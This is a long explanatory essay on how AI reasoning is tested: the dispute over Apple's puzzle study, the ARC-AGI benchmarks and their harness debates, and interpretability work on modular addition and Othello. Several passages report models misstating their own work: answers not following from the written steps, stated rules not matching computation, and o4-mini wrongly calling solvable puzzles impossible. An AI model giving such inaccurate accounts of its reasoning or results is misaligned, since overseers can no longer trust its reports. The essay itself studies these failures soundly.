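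However, the split-up test adds a difficulty, because a model that starts in the middle of a solution has to work out which stage of the procedure it has reached. It wouldn't have to do this if it had made the earlier moves itself. VentureBeat reported a similar complaint from a critic who found that splitting the puzzle made models perform worse because they lost track of earlier moves and the overall strategy.

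### The puzzles with no solution

The more embarrassing objection was that some of the River Crossing puzzles were impossible. Apple's team had given the models a three-person boat for every puzzle with more than three pairs, but a boat that size can't get six or more pairs across safely. The models had received zeros for failing to solve those puzzles.

Shojaee and colleagues removed these puzzles too. They replied that their finding still held, because the models' accuracy had already collapsed at three pairs, where a solution exists. This is a good reply, and it means the evidence now comes mainly from a very short puzzle instead of the long ones.

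Dellibarda Varela and colleagues then tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on only solvable versions, using Apple's prompts with minor changes. It reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a four-person boat, which takes nearly 200 crossings. This took little searching, because a four-person boat allows a simple routine: two pairs cross, one pair rows back, and so on until everyone is over, with every actor beside the right agent throughout. The hardest versions had four or five pairs and a three-person boat, for which few sequences of moves work. Length was a poor predictor of difficulty, which evidently depended on how much searching a puzzle required.

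Gemini also had little trouble with the two-person boat, which Apple had used for its three-pair puzzle. So even in the summer of 2025, not all reasoning models had the failure that mattered most to Apple's argument. Gemini may have memorized the solution, though. Chan found that Claude did much better on the three-pair puzzle when he used its traditional names, "missionaries and cannibals" or "jealous husbands". Sometimes Claude gave the right answer even though its written steps had not led to it. Chan thought Apple's paper was sloppy, but he offered this as the best case for its conclusion.

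### Writing a program instead

Lawsen also asked several models to write a program that prints the 15-disk solution. Those that did so with very high accuracy included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models that had failed Apple's test, though Lawsen ran too few trials for proper statistics. He concluded that the models understood the algorithm and had only failed to write out its results.

Marcus replied that a model can retrieve a program from memory without understanding it. Both he and Apple's researchers compared the puzzle to a calculus exam, which tests whether a student can integrate by hand even though software could do it. Marcus is right about this program, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise for teaching recursion. Its solution must appear often in the training data, and a model would probably produce it whether or not it reasoned.

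A better example comes from Khan and colleagues, who gave OpenAI's o4-mini a Python interpreter and asked it to get 20 pairs across a river with a four-person boat. When its first strategy failed in simulation, it switched to one that kept the pairs together, tested it and got everyone across. GPT-4o, an older model without reasoning training, wrote a program for a plausible but faulty plan and presented the result without noticing the fault. Both models had the same tools, so the tools can't explain the difference. But this was one puzzle, and without Python o4-mini had failed on easier versions and sometimes wrongly declared them logically impossible.

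Marcus also answered the objection that people make mistakes on long puzzles too, saying that we build computers to do what people can't. That is a reasonable standard for judging whether language models are good enough, but not whether they reason, since most people would struggle to dictate 255 moves without an error and nobody concludes that they can't reason. Apple's study included no human scores for comparison.

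### Knowing a procedure and carrying it out

Shojaee and colleagues at Apple found that giving models the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi didn't help, and interpreted this as a weakness in following logical steps. Chan argues that it didn't help because the models had already learned the algorithm.

In reply to this objection, the researchers repeated the test on Checker Jumping, whose solution is less familiar. But their pseudocode for that puzzle is a trial-and-error search, in which the model tries every legal move and backs out of dead ends. The model still has to do all the searching, so the result is weak evidence about whether a model can follow a plan it is given.

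Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. When the models had to answer directly, nearly all of them got the first step right almost every time, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, was less than 50% likely to still be right after 15 turns.

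The models also got worse as they went along, contrary to the assumption of a constant error rate. To find out why, the researchers varied the number of mistakes in the record of a model's earlier answers. The model made more mistakes when the record contained more of them. Larger models had the same problem, but reasoning models from the Qwen3 family did not, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong.

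Sinha and colleagues then looked for the longest list of words that a model could add up in one go with at least 80 per cent accuracy. Without written steps, DeepSeek-V3 managed no more than six, while R1, its reasoning version, managed over 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176.

A small gain in accuracy per step makes a large difference to these lengths. If p is constant, the number of steps that a model can complete with probability s is

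H = ln(s) / ln(p)

H, the number of steps a model can complete with an even chance of making no errors, is 69 at 99 per cent accuracy per step, 693 at 99.9 per cent and 6,931 at 99.99 per cent. Those are enough steps to solve the Tower of Hanoi with six, nine and twelve disks respectively. A model could therefore go from failing Apple's test to passing most of it by making fewer errors per step, with no new ability to solve problems.

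The experiment shows that a model can fail at a long task when there is nothing to work out, but not that this is what happened in Apple's puzzles. Sums are also easier to extend than the Tower of Hanoi, because a model can add numbers in any order, whereas each move of a disk depends on where the earlier moves left the disks.

*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) comes closer to an answer. It asked models for the opening moves of the 10-disk puzzle, with the disks' labels shuffled so that a memorised solution would be useless. Accuracy collapsed as the number of moves grew, following the curve predicted by the paper's formula for accumulating small errors. The paper concludes that reasoning did not fail. The shuffled labels do make memory an unlikely source of the correct moves, but a good fit to the curve doesn't show whether a model made mistakes in carrying out a sound method or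 lacked a sound method. *LEAD* (2026) separates these possibilities more directly. It supplies the best strategy and has the model write out the position after every move, so that choosing a wrong move can be distinguished from losing track of a disk.

### Where the dispute stands

In 2026 Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that Apple's results were "wrong". He attributed them to a quirk in how developers had trained now-obsolete models, and added that "modern models starting with GPT-5.5 do not suffer from this issue". He also thought it would be interesting to rerun the tests. Nobody outside OpenAI appears to have published such a test of GPT-5.5 or its successors.

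*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (April 2026) comes closest to testing Bubeck's claim. It tested models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on nine puzzles, and argues that accuracy still collapses once a puzzle needs more steps than a model can keep track of. But those two models are older than GPT-5.5, so this doesn't contradict Bubeck. His claim is plausible, given how quickly models improved on the planning tasks with scrambled names, and it would be easy to check.

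Kambhampati thinks that Apple found what he calls the inference horizon, the puzzle length beyond which a model's training no longer enables it to succeed. He thinks newer models have extended this horizon, usually without learning the algorithm. To refute him, a model would have to keep succeeding as the puzzles got longer, not just score higher on the same ones.

Tal Linzen of New York University and Google, whose laboratory had published results like Apple's, told Quanta Magazine that people want an AI system to apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not they call that reasoning. A company that has a model reconcile 2,000 invoices has the same problem whether the model lost track of its steps or never had a method. Apple's scores were therefore informative about reliability even without an explanation of why the models failed, at least for models working without tools.

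### What a failure can show

Failure on a puzzle is evidence against reasoning only to the extent that other causes can be ruled out. At R1's accuracy of 99.3 per cent per move, a system that had a method would still fail 82 per cent of the 8-disk puzzles through slips alone. If a system with no method always fails, the likelihood ratio is 0.82, so a failure there barely lowers the odds that the system reasons. With the same accuracy, a system that had a method would fail the 11-move River Crossing puzzle only 7 per cent of the time, so a failure there multiplies the odds by 0.07. Failure on this short puzzle was therefore much stronger evidence than the failures on long puzzles that made the headlines.

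Even failure on a short puzzle has more than one possible explanation. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists three for a similar case, in which models answer direct questions about what other people believe but don't act on those beliefs. The models may lack the ability, they may have it but not use it unprompted, or they may represent the beliefs internally without any link to what they do. Each explanation predicts different test results. If a prompt to think about the other person's beliefs fixes the problem, for example, the model had the ability. Apple's team ran some checks of this kind, on randomness and on supplying the algorithm, but was hurt by skipping simpler ones. Reading the transcripts would have revealed Claude's refusals, and trying to solve the puzzles themselves would have exposed the impossible ones.

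A failure is also evidence about the system that failed. Shojaee and colleagues tested a handful of models but wrote of possible barriers facing "current approaches", a claim that extends to models that didn't exist yet. Chan argues that such a claim needs either a theorem that applies to real models or a trend that holds across many of them, along with some reason to expect that researchers won't get around the problem. If a retest confirms Bubeck's claim, Apple's results will no longer be a good guide to current models, but that wouldn't make them wrong about Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

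## What happened to the test built to resist memorisation?

The Tower of Hanoi and the river-crossing puzzles are well known, so a model that solves one may be repeating something from its training data. In 2019 François Chollet, then a software engineer at Google, released the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a test made of new puzzles, each with its own rule. Two harder versions have followed, and AI systems now score above 90 per cent on both. Chollet and his colleagues often said in advance what they expected, so we can compare their expectations with what happened.

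### Skill that money can buy

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start and how much experience it needed. By this definition, a program that beats every chess champion isn't necessarily intelligent, because its developers may have written the skill in by hand or trained the program on millions of games. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that now runs the test, argues that unlimited training data lets developers "buy" skill, which hides how well the system itself generalises.

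Without its weighting terms, Chollet's formula is roughly

intelligence = average over tasks of GD / (P + E)

All three quantities are measured against the shortest program that would solve the task. GD, the generalisation difficulty, is the share of that program that the training examples don't supply. P is the share the system started with, and E is the share it gained from experience. Suppose two systems become equally good at a task with a GD of 0.6. If the first had a P of 0.2 and an E of 0.1, its ratio of GD to P + E is 2. If the second had a P of 0.8 and an E of 0.4, its ratio is 0.5, so by this measure the first is four times as intelligent.

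No general method exists for finding the shortest program, so nobody can calculate the formula for a real system. ARC is a practical substitute. Every solver gets the same few examples, and the puzzles draw only on knowledge that young children have, such as what an object is and how to count. If P and E are about the same for everyone, the percentage of puzzles solved should reflect intelligence. This stops working when a developer trains a system on many similar puzzles, which raises P but leaves the scoring method unchanged.

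Some readers also doubted the definition of intelligence behind ARC. In the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), one speaker doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence comes down to efficient learning. But the speaker finds it hard to deny that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence, and ARC depends only on that weaker claim.

### One puzzle

An ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The example below is invented and simpler than most. G is green, Y is yellow and a dot is an empty square.

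```
Example 1                  Example 2                  Test

. . . . .    . . . . .     . . . . .    . . . . .     G G G G .
. G G G .    . G G G .     . G G G .    . G G G .     G . . G .
. G . G . -> . G Y G .     . G . . . -> . G . . .     G G G G . -> ?
. G G G .    . G G G .     . . . . .
. . . . .    . . . . .     . . . . .    . . . . .     . G . G .
```

Most people would say that yellow fills any space that green closes off. In Example 2 the green wall has a gap, so nothing changes. The answer to the test puts yellow in the two squares inside the box and leaves the bottom row unchanged.

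A different rule also fits both examples: put yellow in any empty square that has green somewhere on both its left and right in the same row. On the test grid, this rule fills the box correctly but also colours the middle of the bottom row, so it fails. If the test grid had no green squares in its bottom row, both rules would give the same answer, and a grader who saw only the finished grid couldn't tell which one the solver had used.

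### From 20 per cent to o3

According to ARC Prize, Chollet hypothesised in 2019 that existing methods could not easily beat the test. The winner of the first contest, in 2020, solved 20 per cent of the hidden puzzles. Two teams shared first place in 2023 with 30 per cent. Chollet and Mike Knoop then launched the ARC Prize contest, with a grand prize for an open-source system that could reach 85 per cent on limited hardware. Nobody won the grand prize in 2024, but ARC Prize (2024) reported that the best score rose from 33 to 55.5 per cent during the contest.

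Ordinary language models did far worse. By Chollet's account, their scores rose from 0 per cent with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5 per cent with GPT-4o in 2024. Over much the same period, scores on MMLU, the 57-subject exam, roughly doubled. The contrast was good evidence for his view that more training data could make models better at exams without making them able to handle something new.

On 20 December 2024 Chollet announced that an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had scored 75.7 per cent on the test, at about $20 a puzzle. With 172 times as much computing, it had scored 87.5 per cent. ARC Prize first estimated that the second run cost around $3,000 a puzzle, and later raised the estimate to perhaps $30,000.

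Chollet conceded that the result was a "step-function increase" in what AI could do, and that o3 could adapt to new tasks in a way that earlier GPT models could not. But he also wrote "I don't think o3 is AGI yet", because it still failed some very easy puzzles. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means roughly a system as broadly capable as a person.) He predicted that o3 might score below 30 per cent on the next version of the test even with heavy computing, while a smart person would still score over 95 per cent without training. He added that we would know AGI had arrived when nobody could make up tasks that were easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

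o3's score came with a complication, which Chollet disclosed. OpenAI had trained this o3 on 75 per cent of the public training puzzles. Those puzzles exist for that purpose, but it means that the test did not compare o3 with someone who was seeing the format for the first time.

### The same format, made harder

ARC-AGI-2 appeared in March 2025, and the original test became ARC-AGI-1. The new puzzles had the same format, but ARC Prize described them as "resistant to brute force" and said on its website that "scale is not enough". Chollet's prediction held for the version of o3 that OpenAI released in April, which solved under 3 per cent of the new puzzles. The 2025 contest drew 1,455 teams, and the best entry scored 24 per cent at $0.20 a puzzle.

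Commercial models with extra software around them improved much faster. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) describes how the start-up Poetiq combined OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with its own software and reached 75 per cent on the public puzzles in December 2025, for under $8 per puzzle. In its review of the year, ARC Prize (2025) attributed much of the recent progress to "refinement loops", in which a system proposes a solution, checks it and revises it. ARC puzzles suit this method because a system can reject any program that doesn't turn the example inputs into the example outputs, without needing the test answer.

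The same review gave a reason to be cautious about rising scores. Models receive each puzzle as a grid of numbers, and one model's reasoning referred to the correct colours for those numbers although nobody had told it the colours. Its training data evidently included ARC material, though not necessarily the hidden puzzles. Training had therefore given it practice with the format, which is the kind of advantage that a score doesn't account for and that Chollet's definition was meant to exclude.

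By the end of the 2026 contest, even systems running offline on modest hardware could solve most of the puzzles. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25 per cent on the private puzzles and that four teams passed 85 per cent. ARC Prize released these final results on 4 December.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one of the top-ranked systems. It uses an open model with 176 billion parameters, compressed to run on four graphics cards for twelve hours. Several copies of the model work on a puzzle separately, writing and testing programs that might carry out the transformation. Another copy then inspects their solutions and revises the answers. The best version scored 87.22 on the contest's public leaderboard. Frieder credits a combination of many design and training choices, with no single one being decisive.

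None of these scores adjusts for how much the systems had learned beforehand, although that was the point of the 2019 definition. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of ARC systems, found that some with similar accuracy differed more than a thousandfold in efficiency. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a cheap system, a small transformer trained from scratch on ARC puzzles alone in an hour and a half on one graphics card. It solved 44 per cent of ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation puzzles but only 7 per cent of ARC-AGI-2's. By the end of 2026, a model with 76 million parameters, also trained from scratch, had reached 35.69 per cent on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard.

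Vakde considers the benchmark unsaturated as a measure of how much a system can learn from little data. Chollet's formula supports this view, because under it a system that scores 44 per cent after training on a thousand puzzles might rank above one that scores 90 per cent after training on much of the web.

### Did the models find the intended rule?

Melanie Mitchell had found GPT-4 brittle in earlier work on letter puzzles and digit grids. *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (2025), by Claas Beger, Mitchell and colleagues, tested whether models solve ARC-style puzzles for the right reasons. Models had to state the rule as well as produce the finished grid. The puzzles came from ConceptARC, a simpler set that Mitchell's group had built around single ideas such as inside and outside.

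When the grids were presented as text, the best models matched people's accuracy. But the rules they stated often relied on surface features that happened to fit, and they gave the intended rule considerably less often than people did. When the grids were presented as images, accuracy fell sharply, yet a substantial share of the stated rules were the intended ones, and the models had trouble applying them. Accuracy alone had therefore overstated the models' ability on text and understated it on images.

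The finding makes a high ARC score weaker evidence of human-like abstraction, but it does less damage to the claim that the models reason. The left-and-right rule in the invented puzzle above is logical and fits every example, so a solver who found it would have drawn an inference, though not the one most people find natural. The study also relies on models' own accounts of their rules, and those accounts don't always match what the models compute.

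A rule that only happens to fit a puzzle should fail on a slightly different one, so varying the puzzle could test the rule without relying on anyone's explanation. *PotARCin* (2026) does this with ARC-AGI-1, which reasoning models had nearly saturated, by checking whether a model that has inferred a rule can reuse it in closely related cases.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced the pairs of grids with small video games. A player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured squares and a list of permitted actions. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to act, watch what changes and form a theory. This makes it harder to succeed with a rule that fits only what the player has seen so far, because the next few moves may contradict it.

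Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the score compares the number of actions a system takes on each level with a baseline from people playing for the first time. A system can score 100 per cent only by finishing every level of every game at least as efficiently as the baseline. At least within a game, the test now counts experience, which the earlier versions held fixed.

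*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the test, reported that people could solve all of the games. The best AI model scored 0.51 per cent. Newer models did no better at first. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

These figures overstate the gap between the models and an ordinary person, because "people can solve every game" does not mean that each person solved every game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimated from the official logs that the average human tester would have scored 48 per cent, which is still about a hundred times the models' scores that spring.

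In July, GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's next model, scored 7.8 per cent. OpenAI found this strange because the model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. OpenAI's explanation started an argument about what the test measured.

### What the model was allowed to remember

A harness is the software around a model that gives it the task, stores its notes and passes on its actions. In ARC-AGI-3, the harness sends the model the current state of the game, receives an action, carries it out and sends the new state. A game can take hundreds of actions, so the model's performance depends heavily on what information is still in its context at each one.

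OpenAI identified two problems in the official harness. First, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote private reasoning about how the game worked before each action, and the harness discarded this reasoning once the model had acted. On the next turn, the model received its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them. Second, the harness deleted the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters.

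OpenAI reran the public games with two settings from its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning from turn to turn. The other, called compaction, summarises a long history instead of cutting it off as the official harness does. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it wrote a sixth as much text. It spent less time thinking before each action because it no longer had to work out the game again each time.

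ARC Prize had kept its harness simple so that it would measure the model's intelligence, without that of the people who build software for it. The Decoder reported that, in tests with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 with a hand-made harness scored 97.1 per cent on a game that the harness's designers knew and 0 per cent on one that they didn't.

Chollet responded to OpenAI by ruling out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He accepted general settings that a company offers to all its customers, "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported". He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies could make comparisons less equal.

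ARC Prize now reports two figures, one from its standard harness and one from a provider adapter. The standard harness works the same way for every company's models and lets a model carry forward the notes it writes. The provider adapter also keeps the model's private reasoning, in a form ARC Prize can't read, and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results on non-public games for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's next major model. The effort setting controls how much the model reasons.

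| Effort setting | Standard harness | Cost | Provider adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

The usual comparison of 62.7 with 99.9 per cent takes the best result from each column. The gap is at least 35 points at every setting, and 80 at low effort. Extra reasoning made almost no difference with the adapter, presumably because the games were no longer hard for the model. It generally helped a lot with the standard harness, perhaps because it let Astra work out again what it had lost, or write better notes. Every run cost more than the $10,000 maximum in ARC Prize's published policy.

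The news site EconoTimes reported in October 2026 that OpenAI's announcement highlighted the higher figure. The argument for using that figure is that OpenAI trains and sells its models with their reasoning retained, so a test that removes the reasoning measures a setup nobody uses. ARC Prize defends the lower figure on the grounds that all models face the same conditions and that a future AGI should be able to succeed using only its own notes.

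The adapter figure is the better measure of whether the model can work out an unfamiliar game. The adapter contains no knowledge of the games, so it can't be supplying the answers. ARC Prize's policy also aims to test AI systems and people by the same procedure, and the human players could remember their earlier thinking. OpenAI blamed the low scores on lost memory, and the scores rose once the model had its memory back, which suggests the obstacle was real. The standard figure measures something narrower, how well a model can decide what to write down for itself, but it is a fairer basis for comparing companies because nobody outside them can inspect what their adapters preserve.

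The choice of harness affects which model ranks first. In the December results, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led on the standard harness with 81.2 per cent, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra on 70.3. With a provider adapter, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100 per cent. Google's Gemini 4 Argon also improved with an adapter, from 49.8 to 97.5 per cent, so the effect isn't limited to OpenAI.

Harnesses that go beyond memory are harder to judge. Zeng and colleagues built one that has a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens in the game, and use it to plan. On the public games it reached 99 per cent with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and 95 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored 13.3 per cent on the official harness. Part of the gain came from replaying any game that scored below 80, using a stronger model or setting, and keeping the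 better result. The models still had to discover the rules, but people had told them how to do it, and the test was meant partly to find out whether models could work that out themselves.

Designers' help isn't always useful, though. Tufa Labs, which made the leading open-source entry at the end of June, had a small model play by writing and running Python (ARC Prize, 2026). It found that hand-made tools made the model worse and that the model did better when it improvised. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest in December with 72.56 per cent.

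### How Astra played

With the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra invented a shorthand for its notes. In one game, where the player lengthens and shortens coloured bars, it wrote plans such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", where the first number of each pair stood for a colour. In a separate test that let it run code, it wrote a maze solver for a game with guards, added rules for combat and then for moving patrols, and used another program to compare its predictions with what it saw.

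A system could hardly keep such notes by recalling a stored solution, because they record the rules of games it had not seen. They are also more informative than most chains of thought because much of Astra's later play had to depend on them. With the standard harness, they were the main thing Astra could carry from one turn to the next.

Astra also learned quickly. At maximum effort with the adapter, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer on average. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among people who completed it, so it leaves out everyone who gave up. Before the launch, ARC Prize's staff thought that even a system able to finish the games would need far more exploration than a person. They now say this is true only of brute-force methods.

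The action count measures only part of efficiency as Chollet's formula defines it. It covers experience within a game but leaves out everything Astra learned in training. People also bring years of experience, often including video games, so the comparison isn't obviously unfair. But nobody has measured P, the starting knowledge, for either side, so the formula can't determine which of them is more intelligent.

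### Did the standard move?

Although a new version of ARC has followed each success, the dates mostly suggest that the standard was not raised just because machines had met it. Chollet's 2019 paper listed weaknesses in the test and possible improvements, including new puzzles, contests that would expose shortcuts, and an interactive format. When he announced o3's score in December 2024, he also said that ARC-AGI-2 was coming and predicted how o3 would do on it.

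The third version was public even earlier relative to the results on its predecessor. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview Agent Competition* (2025) let people build systems for five of the new games, and its results came out on 19 August 2025. The best contest entry on ARC-AGI-2 that year solved 24 per cent, and ARC Prize was still calling that test "undefeated" when it described ARC-AGI-3 as in development. ARC Prize therefore could not have designed the new games because systems had already beaten ARC-AGI-2.

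Chollet also wrote in 2019 that a human-level solver of the test could learn, from demonstrations alone, a wide range of tasks that call for human-like fluid intelligence. This is a large claim, but he did not say that the solver would match people at everything. ARC Prize stated when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that saturating it would not be "proof of achieving AGI", and repeated this after Astra's result. The organisers did invite people to equate a pass with AGI by putting "AGI" in the test's name, the kind of label McDermott complained about in 1976.

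ARC Prize accepted early on that AI systems could reason. In its review of 2025, it dated the arrival of "AI reasoning systems" to 2024 and ranked them in importance with the invention of large language models. Since then, it has declined only to call them artificial general intelligence.

ARC's standard for AGI is hard to meet by design: AGI arrives only when nobody can think of a task that is easy for people and hard for AI. Failing one ARC test is therefore enough to rule a system out, but passing one only leads the designers to look for another such task. Chollet said this openly in 2024, so he has not changed the rule. But it means that a passing score can't show that a particular system has reached AGI, which would be established only if the designers ran out of ideas for new tasks.

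ARC-AGI-4, which ARC Prize hopes to launch in the first quarter of 2027, departs further from the original plan. Faisal reports that it will target an "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas, not just applying known ones. The earlier versions were persuasive because nearly everyone can learn an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. Few people can produce a new idea on demand, so unless the new tasks turn out to be easy for ordinary people, a model's failure on them won't be evidence of the gap that Chollet described in 2024.

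## What can the inside of a network show?

A model can complete an ARC grid correctly using a rule the designer didn't intend, and the rule it states may not match what it computed. Some researchers therefore study the computation itself, in a field called mechanistic interpretability. Unlike psychologists, they can read every connection in a network, record every number that passes through it, and change any of those numbers to see what happens.

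A large model has billions of unlabeled connections, so researchers usually begin by locating a candidate circuit, a set of components whose activity seems to follow something relevant to the task. They then delete a component (ablation) or overwrite its activity with activity from a different problem, and check whether the output changes as their explanation predicts. They need to intervene because many things inside a network correlate with the answer without contributing to it, just as a speedometer needle follows a car's speed without affecting it.

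A successful prediction is also stronger evidence when it is specific. If deleting a component lowers the score, the component mattered, but researchers may not know how. They probably know what it does if overwriting it changes the model's answer to one they named in advance.

### Adding numbers on a circle

The best-known success involves a tiny network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, where the count returns to 0 after 112, so 100 + 20 = 7. The network trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon got all of those right but did badly on the rest, as one would expect if it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this kind of delayed jump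 grokking.

Nanda and colleagues worked out what had replaced the memorised answers. The network places each number on a circle, like the hours on a clock face. If a number a sits at the angle wa, the network stores cos(wa) and sin(wa), which give the point's horizontal and vertical position. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, and the network can do this by multiplying the positions it already has:

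cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

For example, on a clock, three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. Each hour takes up 30 degrees, so 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90. Without a separate step for passing 12, the first formula gives 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87, which is the cosine of 30 degrees, the angle for 1.

The network then gives each possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is right. On a single circle of 113 points, the point next to the right answer scores almost as high, at 0.998. The network widens the gap by adding up the scores from five circles, each with the numbers in a different order. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the next number up would score about −2, because the two are far apart on most of the circles.

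The network's internal activity fitted this description closely. For example, the formula requires two multipliers to be equal, and on one circle the network computed roughly 44.6 cos(wa)cos(wb) − 43.6 sin(wa)sin(wb). The researchers replaced 433 of the 512 neurons in the main layer with formulas, and accuracy didn't change. The network performed much worse when they deleted any one of the five frequencies (the values of w that define the circles), and better when they deleted everything except those five.

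That last result did a lot to persuade people that the network had learned a procedure. A network that had only stored a list of answers should fail when someone deletes 95 per cent of the frequencies it could be using. The explanation also showed that the circuit began to form after about 1,400 passes, although accuracy on unseen sums didn't jump until after 9,400. Between those points, the network's test score made it look as if it had only memorised answers, but a general method was already forming.

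Following a procedure is not necessarily reasoning, though. The network applies the same operations in the same order to every sum, so its procedure would not count as reasoning under a definition that requires the number of steps to depend on the problem.

### Clock or pizza?

In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained similar networks to add modulo 59 to see whether these would learn the same method. They reported two methods. The one described above, which they called the Clock, requires the network to multiply, which a transformer can do through its attention mechanism. When they held the attention constant, the network learned a different method, which they called the Pizza.

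A Pizza network also puts numbers on a circle, but it takes the point halfway between the two numbers. All pairs with the same sum have halfway points on one line through the centre, so the line identifies the sum. On a 12-hour clock, the halfway points for 1 and 5 and for 2 and 4 both lie on the line from 9 to 3. The method breaks down when the numbers are opposite each other. The halfway point for 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the one for 2 and 8, although the sums are different. The scores for a candidate answer c show the same weakness:

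Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the Pizza score is zero when a and b are opposite each other on a circle. Zhong and colleagues tested for this weakness by limiting the networks to fewer circles. With one circle, the Pizza network got 32.8 per cent of sums right, and none at certain distances between a and b. With three circles it got 91.4 per cent, because some circles worked at distances where others failed. The Clock network got 100 per cent with three circles.

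McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, a group centred on McGill University, have since disputed the contrast. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), they argue that all these networks follow one abstract algorithm. Each neuron responds to a set of numbers that includes the right answer, and the network picks the number that best fits all the sets. This is an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which implies, for example, that 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Their follow-up, *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), examined networks that Zhong's group had published. Just after the attention step, where Clock and Pizza should differ, the two were nearly identical, and both looked like the Pizza. The group concluded that the Clock is possible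 in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

If the McGill group is right, a celebrated explanation misdescribed how the network combines the two angles, even though it passed its deletion tests. Those tests established only which frequencies the network needed. Neither side thinks the trained networks look up their answers, so the dispute doesn't undermine the claim that a network can learn a general method from examples.

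### A board, but no gravity

The board game Othello, unlike addition modulo 113, involves a changing situation to keep track of. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, and every move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs, which then changes colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a language model on 20 million games of random legal moves, written as lists of squares. The training data did not include the board or the rules. After training, the next move the model ranked highest was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before training.

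Li and colleagues then chose one of the four possible opening moves and left every game that began with it out of the training data. The model's error rate was still only 0.02 per cent on games it couldn't have memorised.

To find out whether the model kept track of the board, they used probes. A probe is a small separate network that learns to read a fact from another network's activity, here whether a square is black, white or empty. The best probe got 1.7 per cent of squares wrong. Probes of the same kind got at least 25 per cent wrong on an untrained copy of the model, so the probe wasn't working out the position by itself.

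The researchers next altered the model's activity until the probe read one disc as a different colour. This changed which moves would be legal, and the model's predictions tended to change to match. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the discovery to hearing someone call out legal moves in your game and then finding the board position laid out in two kinds of seeds.

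Li and colleagues found that a linear probe, which can only take weighted sums, was wrong about more than 20 per cent of squares, and they inferred that the model stored the board in a complicated form. Nanda and others corrected this account in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). They found that the model records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, which a linear probe can read easily. The earlier linear probes did poorly because they were trained to identify discs as black or white, and black is the player about to move on one turn and the opponent on the next.

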